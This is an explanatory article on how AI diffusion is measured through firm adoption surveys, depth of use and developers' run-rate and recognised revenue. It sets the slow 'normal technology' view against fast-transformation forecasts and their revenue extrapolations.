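# AI adoption, usage and developer revenue as evidence of how fast AI is spreading

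## What diffusion means and how it is measured

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, measured by both how many people have it and how much they use it. Researchers track the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through surveys of firms, counts of users and the revenue of the companies that build the models. In 2026 these sources gave very different impressions. About a fifth of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI, while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in about twelve times as much revenue in the three months to 30 September as in the same months of 2025, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

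Forecasters also disagree about how quickly AI will affect the economy. The slow-diffusion view is that its effects will take decades, as those of electricity and computers did, because organisations and institutions change slowly. The fast-transformation view is that AI will become central to the economy within a few years. The survey figure seems to favour the first view and the revenue figure the second, but both figures can be correct because they measure different things.

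### From invention to diffusion

Invention comes first, when researchers find out how to make a machine do something new, such as write working computer code. A company then has to turn that ability into a product, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a program that writes and changes software on a user's instructions). Adoption happens when a firm or person starts using the product, and diffusion is the total of those adoptions and the use that follows them across the economy.

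Each step can stall. Coding went through all of them quickly, but *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026) notes that Anthropic and its rivals are still looking for ways to open up a much bigger market beyond coding. A striking test result for a new model is therefore evidence about invention but only weak evidence about the later steps.

The adoption rate is the share of firms or people who report using a technology in a stated period. It depends heavily on how the question is worded. In autumn 2025 the Census Bureau was asking firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks, and Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put the share at 11% after weighting the answers by employment. The same article cites a survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues, which found that 37% of Americans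 used generative AI at work that September. It also cites one by Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and colleagues, which found that 12.6% of working-age adults used it at work every day. These figures could all be right, since a manager may not know what the staff do with a chatbot, or may not count drafting an email as producing goods and services.

A single survey can yield several adoption rates, depending on how much use counts as adoption. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 88% of small and medium-sized businesses had used AI at some point, 74% used it at least occasionally and 44% used it frequently. The choice of rate also affects comparisons between firms. Firms whose revenue grew in 2025 had tried AI at about the same rate as firms whose revenue stayed flat, but 57% of the growing firms used it frequently, compared with 29%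 of those with flat revenue. PYMNTS does not claim that AI caused the growth.

Adoption rates don't measure depth of use, which is how much adopters use the technology, in hours, tasks or spending. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its American small-business programme in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Alumni of the programme are hardly typical owners, so the 86% is a poor guide to small firms in general. The gap between the two figures is more informative, because both come from the same people.

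Hours of use measure depth more directly, but the result depends on whose hours are counted. In February 2026 the US National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, while the executives used it for about 1.5 hours a week on average and 28% of them never used it, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). *High hopes*, from the newsletter klementoninvesting, wrongly presents the 1.5 hours as a figure for whole companies. An executive's hours are a weak proxy for those of a programmer or a call-centre worker.

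### The S-curve and its ceiling

Adoption of a successful technology usually follows an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then levelling off at a ceiling. The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

f(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is the share of firms using the technology at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, and t0 is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Well before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula reduces to roughly L × exp(k(t − t0)), which is exponential growth at rate k. L and t0 affect these early values only through the product L × exp(−k × t0), so a high ceiling with a late midpoint can give almost the same early numbers as a low ceiling with an early midpoint.

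Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of firms use a new tool in year 0, 3.2% in year 1 and 5% in year 2. Three quite different curves fit:

| Ceiling L | k | Midpoint t0 | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.549 | 4.0 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 7.3% | 12.7% | 19.3% |
| 40% | 0.499 | 5.9 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 7.6% | 15.6% | 35.4% |
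| 80% | 0.478 | 7.7 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 7.8% | 17.5% | 60.2% |

In year 3, the highest and lowest curves are only half a percentage point apart, a gap that an ordinary survey could easily miss. By year 10, the tool has either stalled at just under a fifth of firms or reached three fifths of them.

Only the slowdown in growth can distinguish the curves in the data. On a logistic curve the proportional growth rate is k(1 − f/L), so it falls as adoption f approaches the ceiling L. Between years 2 and 3, adoption grows by 46% with a 20% ceiling and by 55% with an 80% ceiling. An error of half a percentage point in the year 3 survey would hide that difference.

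Even a visible slowdown, like the two recorded in 2025, could reflect a ceiling, a pause or noise. In Hartley's survey, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. Mint also cites Ramp, a financial technology firm, whose measure of AI use at American firms climbed to 40% early that year and then levelled off. The formula also treats the ceiling, L, as fixed, which is an unrealistic assumption for AI. AI companies release new products every few months, and more firms have a use for a tool that drafts emails and keeps the accounts than for one that only drafts emails.

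### Recognised revenue and run-rate revenue

Revenue avoids the vagueness of survey questions, but companies report it in two ways that are easy to confuse. Recognised revenue is the sales a company booked in a past period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, usually by multiplying the latest month by 12, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

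Anthropic uses a variant that multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12, as Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, drawing on the company's filing for its stock-market listing. By this method, its run rate on 31 October 2026 was about $81 billion. Its recognised revenue for the quarter to 30 September was $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion annualised. The run rate is higher mostly because it covers a later period. The quarter's sales centre on mid-August and the 28-day window on mid-October, and growth of about 9% a month between the two would account for the whole difference.

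The gap between run rate and booked revenue gets wider over a full year of fast growth. Willison records that Anthropic put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that the company booked only $4.59 billion that year. Comparing one company's run rate with another's annual revenue, or with a country's output for the previous year, makes the first company look bigger than it was.

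The run rate is the more recent figure but the less certain one. Anthropic cautions that it is not a forecast and that it relies on internal data no outside party has verified (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). The Irish Times also reports that 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage rather than subscriptions, and customers who pay by use can cut back at short notice.

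### Turning growth into an annual factor

Converting monthly and quarterly growth rates to an annual growth factor makes them comparable. This factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied in a year at its current pace. It is (1 + g)^12 for monthly growth g and (1 + q)^4 for quarterly growth q. Growth of 10% a month gives 1.1^12, or about 3.1. Adding 10% twelve times would give only 2.2 because it ignores compounding. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln F, where F is the annual factor, so a quantity with a factor of 3.1 doubles roughly every seven months.

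The choice of period can change the answer enormously. Henry Blodget, an analyst who made his name in the dotcom bubble, estimated Anthropic's month-to-month revenue growth at 88% in February 2026 and 4% in September. Ehsan calculated a rise of about 14% in the run rate during October. Converted to annual factors, these estimates and the company's quarterly accounts look like this:

| Growth measured | Source | Increase | Annual growth factor |
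|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, one month | Blodget, in The Irish Times | 88% | about 1,950 |
| September 2026, one month | Blodget, in The Irish Times | 4% | 1.6 |
| October 2026, one month (run rate) | Ehsan | 14% | 4.8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 on the second | Ehsan | 46.7% | 4.6 |
| Third quarter of 2026 on the third quarter of 2025 | Ehsan | 1,127% | 12.3 |

All five rows describe one company within about a year. The first is not a realistic forecast, since no business of that size multiplies its sales by 1,950 in a year. The September figure worried some investors before the listing, but growth in October was several times faster. Anthropic had said seasonal effects might be one reason for the summer lull. A single month is too short to show whether growth is taking off or reaching a limit. The twelvefold figure covers a longer period, but it includes the spring surge and so overstates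 the pace at the end.

### Why the measures move at different speeds

What a developer earns from firms is the product of several quantities:

revenue = number of firms × adoption rate × AI spending per adopter × the developer's share of that spending

When the number of firms using AI, their average spending and a developer's share of that spending all grow, the developer's revenue grows by the product of the three growth factors. In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 firms, 150 use AI in the first year and spend $10,000 each, and one developer gets a tenth of the money, or $150,000. In the second year, 200 firms use AI and spend $45,000 each, and the developer gets a fifth, or $1.8 million. The adoption rate rises from 15% to 20%, total spending on AI rises sixfold, and the developer's revenue rises twelvefold (1.33 × 4.5 × 2).

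The measures also have different limits. If a fifth of firms use AI, the adoption rate can at most multiply by five. The number of users cannot exceed the population, but spending per adopter has no comparable limit. User counts can also rise quickly without bringing in any money if the new users are on a free plan.

A survey that gives every firm equal weight will also miss most of what happens at the largest customers. According to EconoTimes, about 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the twelve months to September 2026. Together they brought in at least $2.5 billion, but they would barely affect a count of millions of firms.

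Some counts of customers mix breadth with depth. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the number of Anthropic customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. The company also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers had raised their spending about ninefold. Many of the 11,900 were therefore probably smaller customers a year earlier who had since crossed the $100,000 line, rather than new adopters.

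Falling prices, by contrast, can cause revenue to understate the growth in use. Anthropic said that one of its recent models completed tasks 40% more cheaply than its predecessor. If bills fell by as much, customers would have to run two thirds more tasks to bring revenue back to its previous level.

The contrast between adoption by a fifth of firms and a twelvefold rise in revenue therefore supports neither view until it is clear why revenue is growing. If adopters are spending more because they use AI for more of their work, AI is diffusing in a way that a survey of adoption rates will not show. But one developer's revenue can also rise sharply because it is taking customers from another, even if the economy as a whole uses no more AI than before.

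### When AI would count as economically central

The fast-transformation view needs a test that it could fail, and "central to the economy" is too vague to be one. A workable measure would count AI as central if either the revenue of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI) reaches about 1% of world output or people use AI in a large share of all working hours.

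Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* cites World Bank figures that put world output at $118 trillion in 2025, so the revenue branch requires about $1.2 trillion a year. Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion is about 0.07% of world output. It would take about fifteen companies with that much revenue to reach $1.2 trillion.

The 1% threshold is a convention for comparing developer revenue with economic output. It doesn't measure AI's share of the economy, because output counts only value added, while revenue includes money that developers pass on to suppliers of computing power. Developer revenue also leaves out what other software companies earn from products built on the models, and any benefit to users beyond the price they pay. A long price war could keep revenue under $1.2 trillion even if AI did a great deal of the world's work.

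The hours branch is meant to cover that case. The executives in the National Bureau of Economic Research survey were far below its threshold, since 1.5 hours is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. But hours can also understate use. A person may spend ten minutes instructing an agent that then works unattended all afternoon, and a survey of working time would record only the ten minutes.

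## The case that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI will spread slowly in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy as much as electricity did, and they accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They use "normal" to mean that the change will happen over decades, as earlier ones did. They describe this as their median expectation and put no probabilities on it.

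Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their minds about the timing after a year and a half of better models. Narayanan still expected the effects to take "decades, not months or years" in a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation founded partly on the premise that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.

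Some people who reject the reassuring view of AI's dangers still accept the economic argument that AI will spread slowly. The journalist Derek Thompson is one, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). He points to average GDP growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment in jobs that had looked vulnerable. Those figures are consistent with slow change, but fast change might also barely affect them in its first years.

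### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to diffusion into four stages, each with its own speed limit. In the last stage, people and firms adapt to what the tools make possible. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, gives extremely personalised software as an example. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan judged that this adaptation had not really started.

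Turning a model into a product takes longer than the model's test scores suggest. Social media feeds run on increasingly general machine-learning models, yet the systems around those models can still need about a million lines of ordinary code. Where mistakes have serious consequences, developers also have to learn from real-world use, which they can't rush. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round.

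A firm then has to decide whether it can trust the product with a particular job. According to Narayanan, people who deploy AI say reliability is their main concern. A single accuracy score leaves out much of what they need to know. Suppose an agent handles 70 of every 100 invoices correctly. If it always succeeds on the same kinds of invoice, the firm can give it those and leave the rest to staff, but if its failures are unpredictable, someone has to check all 100.

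Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply in that time, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team measured reliability by whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes in its surroundings, recognises its own errors and fails in ways that people can repair. The exact size of the gap means little, because the team chose these measures itself. It matters more that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, because an agent saves far more labour if nobody has to check its work.

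Once a firm has decided to use the tool, its staff have to learn what the tool gets wrong and change their habits. Much of what they know about their work is unwritten, so a model can't simply read it. The learning therefore has to happen sector by sector, and for complex tasks perhaps company by company. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that individual habits at least change predictably, whereas reforms that need many parties to agree are much less certain. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

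People who must answer for AI's mistakes also have reason to adopt it slowly. In medicine, malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation all discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Both figures predate the current models, so they are better evidence of what "using AI" can mean than of how doctors work now.

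Doctors have reason to be careful. A sepsis-prediction tool from the medical-software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. The 2025 essay gives this example, and the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes it.

### Why better models leave the limits in place

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very good model would not remove most of these obstacles, because they lie outside the model. They say in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods could speed up without limit. A model might propose a promising drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

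Software engineering gives the argument a more exact form. Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something that the team can answer for. He puts the writing and debugging at perhaps a third of the total. If a tool makes a share p of a job s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If writing code takes one third of a project's time (p = 1/3), a tool that writes code ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.43. A tool that writes code instantly raises that to 1.5, the maximum. Moving from a very good coding model to a perfect one would therefore speed up the firm's project by about 5%.

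The one-third figure is a rough guess, and the calculation assumes that AI doesn't speed up the other two thirds of the job. A model that could interview customers, draft the specification and test the finished product would speed up that work too, and the ceiling of 1.5 would no longer apply.

Narayanan doubts that this will happen soon, because AI is still much better at tasks whose results a computer can check than at tasks that call for judgement. Kapoor and colleagues offer some evidence from their tests, in which expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. These are early results, though, and original research is a harder standard than most office work, so a model that fails at it could still be quite good at finding out what a customer wants from an invoicing system.

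Narayanan thinks the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Even then he expects no sudden loss of jobs, because trials, regulators and customers would still slow the adoption of a system that improves its own design. If something other than capability limits adoption, AI use should also keep spreading for years even if models stop improving.

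Some of the limits, however, depend on policy. Regulators can approve things faster, and legislators can settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Kapoor and colleagues want reforms of this kind and ask, for instance, how to make drug testing quicker. Narayanan and Kapoor call their framework as much a prescription as a prediction. That makes the forecast harder to judge, because a government can remove a limit it chose to impose.

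### Electricity, computers and the internet

The expectation of "decades" comes mainly from history, especially the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reported that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and that it took roughly two more decades to reach half. A blog post by the software company Cutover gives electricity's share of manufacturing power as 75% in 1929, which is consistent with David's figures, though a vendor's blog is a weak source.

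Factory owners at first gained little productivity from electric motors, because they replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the same shafts and belts. Later they gave each machine its own motor, which let them spread the factory over a single storey and arrange it around the flow of work. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which draws on David, the effect on productivity took nearly 40 years to become visible. Firms also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people, which they could learn only by trial and error.

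Electricity was not unusually slow to spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used about two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries to estimate that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They also found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption is not necessarily getting faster, although a country can adopt a technology long before most of its firms use it heavily.

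Personal computers and the internet spread faster than electricity. According to the US Census Bureau, 8% of American households had a computer in 1984, 37% in 1997 and 51% in 2000. Home internet access rose from 18% of households in 1997 to about 42% in 2000. But the computer's effect on productivity took longer to appear. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

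Generative AI seems to have spread faster than the personal computer on a simple count of users. About 40% of American adults took it up within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for the computer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive while chatbots cost little or nothing, and that the count ignores how many hours people spend on each. They think it quite possible that, after allowing for both, generative AI has spread much more slowly than the computer. Their objection is fair, but their alternative remains a conjecture until someone compares the hours, and researchers dispute what those hours are.

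### Whether the precedents apply to AI

AI needs no new wiring, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors, secure a supply of power and eventually put up a different building. David attributed part of the delay to owners who would not scrap steam-driven plants that still worked, and part to electricity prices, which fell sharply relative to other prices only after about 1914. A firm that subscribes to a chatbot faces neither problem, so some of the 40 years, possibly a large part, should not apply to AI. Firms still need to experiment, because one that adds a chatbot to an unchanged process is in much the same position as a factory with group drive.

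Developers also sell AI over networks that already reach nearly every office, which makes the internet a better precedent than the dynamo. Home internet access more than doubled in three years partly because many households already owned a computer and a telephone line, and AI has a far larger base of existing devices and connections. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight without changing how any of them work. They note that people who took up dial-up internet in the 1990s had often practised at the office or at a friend's house first, and then used it more as prices fell and websites multiplied. AI users get the tool immediately and have to learn how to use it afterwards.

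They concede that instant access has probably made diffusion "slightly faster", but they don't show that the effect is slight. If waiting for equipment took up half the time in earlier cases, removing the wait would cut four decades to two. That is still slow by Silicon Valley's standards, but the difference would matter a great deal to a government planning for AI's spread.

Another reply is that AI can help install itself, unlike the dynamo or the personal computer. A coding agent can write the software that connects a model to a company's old databases. A chatbot can write the training manual and answer staff questions about it. This addresses two of the speed limits, building products and training people.

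The developers still send humans as well. OpenAI employs "forward deployed engineers", who according to Narayanan and Kapoor have worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on tools such as personalised advice about pesticides. If models could already do this work alone, OpenAI would have little reason to pay engineers to do it. But the example dates from 2025, and coding agents have improved since. Even an agent that installed itself perfectly would not speed up every step. An agent that can connect itself to a hospital's records in an hour still can't decide who is liable when it misreads them. If the steps have to happen in sequence, the slowest ones come to take up most of the total time, as deciding and delivering do in the software sum.

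The same history includes one way around these limits, which is for new firms to replace existing ones that don't reorganise. A start-up can design its work around AI from the first day, as the builder of a new factory could design it around electric motors, and then take customers from slower rivals. This competition also takes time, and it works poorly in hospitals, banks and other fields where a newcomer needs a licence. It could happen quickly in software, advertising or customer support.

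Narayanan treats the extreme case, in which AI systems own and run companies, as a dystopia that policy should prevent. He may well be right, but that is an argument about what people should allow, and the precedent of the dynamo doesn't help predict what they will allow.

### What the view implies for 2028

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid dated scenarios on principle. When proponents of a fast transformation asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". A forecast for the end of 2028 therefore has to combine what they have said about the mechanism with some inference:

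| Measure | What the view's holders say | What follows for 2028 (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm use | Access to new tools spreads at once, but changes in how people work do not | The share of firms that report using AI keeps rising, without a sudden jump |
| Depth of use | Reorganisation of work has barely begun, and people stay in control of high-stakes tasks | AI figures in a small share of all working hours, and few firms outside software have rebuilt their work around it |
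| Developer revenue | The value of a task tends to fall drastically after people automate it | Revenue grows, but stays far below 1% of world output |

The share of firms using AI is the weakest of the three tests. Most firms could report some use by 2028 and this view could still be right, provided the use consisted of drafting emails and summarising meetings. A low share would be stronger evidence against fast spread than a high share would be for it.

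Depth of use is a better test because it concerns the stage that should be slowest under the theory. If many insurers, hospitals or law firms had handed whole processes to agents and reorganized their staff around them by 2028, the speed limits would be much weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor believe. They accept something like this in the guide, where they write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong.

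A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology commented that it was probably underestimating diffusion, since AI companies' annual recurring revenue was growing at some of the fastest rates ever. Much of this growth is compatible with the theory that AI will spread slowly. Anthropic's revenue could multiply several times over and still be small compared with the world economy. Where the revenue comes from matters more than how fast it grows. Rapid growth from programmers fits the theory fairly well, because writing code has been an unusually easy part of their job to hand over to AI. The same growth from hospitals and banks would not fit, because under the theory, liability, regulation and old habits should hold AI back longest there.

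## The case that AI will soon be central to the economy

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. In its scenario, AI takes over the programming and then the research at OpenBrain, a fictional company, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for this, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, has updated the forecasts several times since.

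An AI that matched the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task could avoid much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect as firms rearrange their work around each new tool. A firm could employ it like a new colleague, through the email, documents and software the firm already has, and could ask it to plan the reorganisation too. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, expects customers to pay for "drop in remote workers", meaning agents that can take over the job of someone who works from home. Developers would then be competing for the money firms spend on office workers' wages, which is much more than they spend on software. Liability and licensing would still be obstacles in medicine or law, but much office work needs no licence.

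In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They relied most on an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly with the help of its own models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outsiders can't check that estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The estimate also surprised the forecasters, because in August even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4%. The surprise means that the world changed quickly, the model was poor, or both.

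Revenue is a more direct sign of economic importance than any forecast of capability, because it shows that somebody is paying to use AI.

### Extrapolating revenue

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project described a very simple forecasting method, which is to extend the growth of AI revenue until it makes up most of world output. The Project put the annualised revenue of frontier companies at about $20 billion and the annual growth factor at about 4.1. If that factor stays constant, revenue after t years is

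R(t) = $20 billion × 4.1^t

| End of year | Revenue | As a share of 2025 world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $20 billion | 0.02% |
| 2026 | $82 billion | 0.07% |
| 2027 | $340 billion | 0.3% |
| 2028 | $1.4 trillion | 1.2% |
| 2029 | $5.7 trillion | 4.8% |
| 2030 | $23 trillion | 20% |
| 2031 | $95 trillion | 81% |

Revenue reaches $100 trillion after ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) years, or about 6.04, which is the very start of 2032. It passes 1% of world output, the threshold for "economically central", in late 2028. At the end of 2027 its share is still only about 0.3%, so someone who concluded then that AI was a minor industry would be right for only about eleven months.

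The dates in the table depend much less on the starting figure than on the growth factor. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at $30 billion at the start of 2026, 50% more than the Project's figure for the frontier companies. Using that figure brings every date forward by only three and a half months. In contrast, revenue passes the 1% threshold in autumn 2029 with a growth factor of 3, but in late 2031 with a factor of 2. The trend has held so far, and the two companies' combined run rate had reached $105 billion by August 2026.

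The Project admitted that there was something silly about the method, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. It thought AI might be an exception because AI can in principle do everything. Smartphone sales slow once most people own one, but an AI developer that has sold to most programmers can try to sell its next version to accountants.

This is a good reason to expect that revenue could eventually become very large, but not that it will grow steadily. Revenue could stall for years if models became excellent at programming long before they became reliable at accounting. The last figures in the table are also hard to take literally, because customers would have to pay developers a sum equal to four fifths of everything the world produced in 2025. They could do that only if AI had made the world economy much larger. The Project therefore treated the extrapolation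 as one piece of evidence among several and preferred to forecast capabilities directly.

### Linking revenue to capability

Extending a line through time ignores the reasons for the growth. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to include one of them by relating the leading developer's revenue to what its models can do. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. Revenue had so far risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which gives

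R = R0 × 10^((E − E0) / 15)

Here E0 and R0 are today's index score and revenue, and E is a future score. Each extra point raises revenue by about 17%, so five points slightly more than double it. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so the formula implies tenfold annual growth. Anthropic's revenue had grown at about that pace, and the trend continued into the $10 billion range, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

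The forecasters didn't expect this to last. Their median case assumed that Anthropic's revenue was growing by a factor of 5 to 7 a year. At that rate, if the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold for roughly every 18 to 21 points the index gains.

The forecast improves on a plain trend line because it can respond to events. If a shortage of data centres slows AI progress, predicted revenue growth slows too, and if AI speeds up AI research, both accelerate. But the formula leaves out other causes of growth, such as changes in profit margins or in the share of computing power a developer uses to serve customers. It also does not separate new demand from business that Anthropic won from OpenAI. You and Bye calculate that the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025, which is very fast but well short of tenfold.

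Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used the formula to predict capability from revenue. They guessed how much revenue the leading company would have when it reached Automated Coder, their term for an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. They then calculated when revenue would reach that level. They combined this method with two others, and their overall median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

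All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each method feeds into the same model of how quickly computing power and software improve. The forecasters also chose many of the inputs by judgement, and they acknowledge they may have leaned unconsciously towards what they already believed.

The same relationship can give a rough date for when AI will become economically important. To pass the 1% threshold by itself, Anthropic would have to grow its run rate to about fifteen times its October 2026 level. At a factor of 5 to 7 a year, this would take 17 to 20 months, until between March and July 2028. This assumes that the growth pattern Anthropic showed in reaching tens of billions of dollars will continue past a trillion, and there is no evidence yet that it will.

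*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives a reason to doubt the revenue formula. It compares forecasts built on test scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Naam finds that the gap between test scores and real usefulness is widening. If customers pay for usefulness, each new index point should then bring in less additional revenue than the last. A constant gap would not make the formula less accurate, because the past ratio of revenue to index points already includes it.

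### The revenue path in AI 2027

Dean also projected what OpenBrain would earn. He used OpenAI's revenue for 2023 and 2024, then assumed that growth would slow only gradually because agents would attract customers willing to pay high prices:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 billion | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Growth factor | – | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
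| Computing costs | $1.8 billion | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |

OpenBrain, which stands for whichever company is in the lead, doesn't earn more than it spends on computing until 2026. Dean says his financial projections depend heavily on the scenario's rapid gains in capability. The $140 billion is therefore an estimate of what a company would earn if AI improved that quickly, and he doesn't offer it as a forecast for any real company.

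In AI 2027, OpenBrain's revenue is only about 0.12% of world output in the year it builds a superintelligence, roughly an eighth of the amount that would count as economically central. This is consistent with the plot, in which the company's most important use of AI is for its own research. Dean expects the leading company to move computing power from customers to that research. Anyone who believes the scenario should therefore expect the large effects on revenue to come after 2027.

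Actual revenue has kept up with the scenario. When the Project first graded its predictions, frontier revenue was 80% of the predicted level. A commenter on the newsletter Second Thoughts, writing as one of the graders, later said that revenue had overtaken the prediction. In the first grading, however, the Project estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% as much as predicted. Revenue can evidently stay close to the scenario's path even when the speedup in AI research, which is supposed to drive the scenario, is far behind.

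### How OpenAI could reach $100 billion

The forecasting company FutureSearch, which helped to write parts of AI 2027, tried to show where so much money could come from. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* starts from a historical pattern, in which the record time for a company to reach $100 billion in annual recurring revenue has fallen by about 40% per decade. OpenAI could continue that pattern by reaching a run rate of $100 billion in mid-2027. FutureSearch then divided the total by type of product:

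| Source of revenue | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $3.8 billion | $14.5 billion | 3.8 |
| Assistants for employees | $2.3 billion | $17.4 billion | 7.6 |
| Agents | $0.5 billion | $62.6 billion | 125 |
| Total | $6.6 billion | $94.5 billion | 14.3 |

FutureSearch's text gives the final total as $99 billion, $4.5 billion more than the sum of the rows. The breakdown also matches Dean's path only loosely. A company that earned $140 billion in 2027 while tripling its revenue each year would have a run rate of about $130 billion by the middle of that year.

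The forecast depends heavily on agents, without which OpenAI's run rate reaches only $32 billion. FutureSearch expected agents to work as personal assistants, customer service representatives, analysts and other knowledge workers, software engineers, and researchers. It argued that a company could charge a good fraction of a worker's salary for an agent and still save its customers a lot of money. At a hypothetical price of $10,000 a year, $62.6 billion would pay for about six million agents. That is far fewer than the world's office workers, but a lot for a product that barely existed in early 2025.

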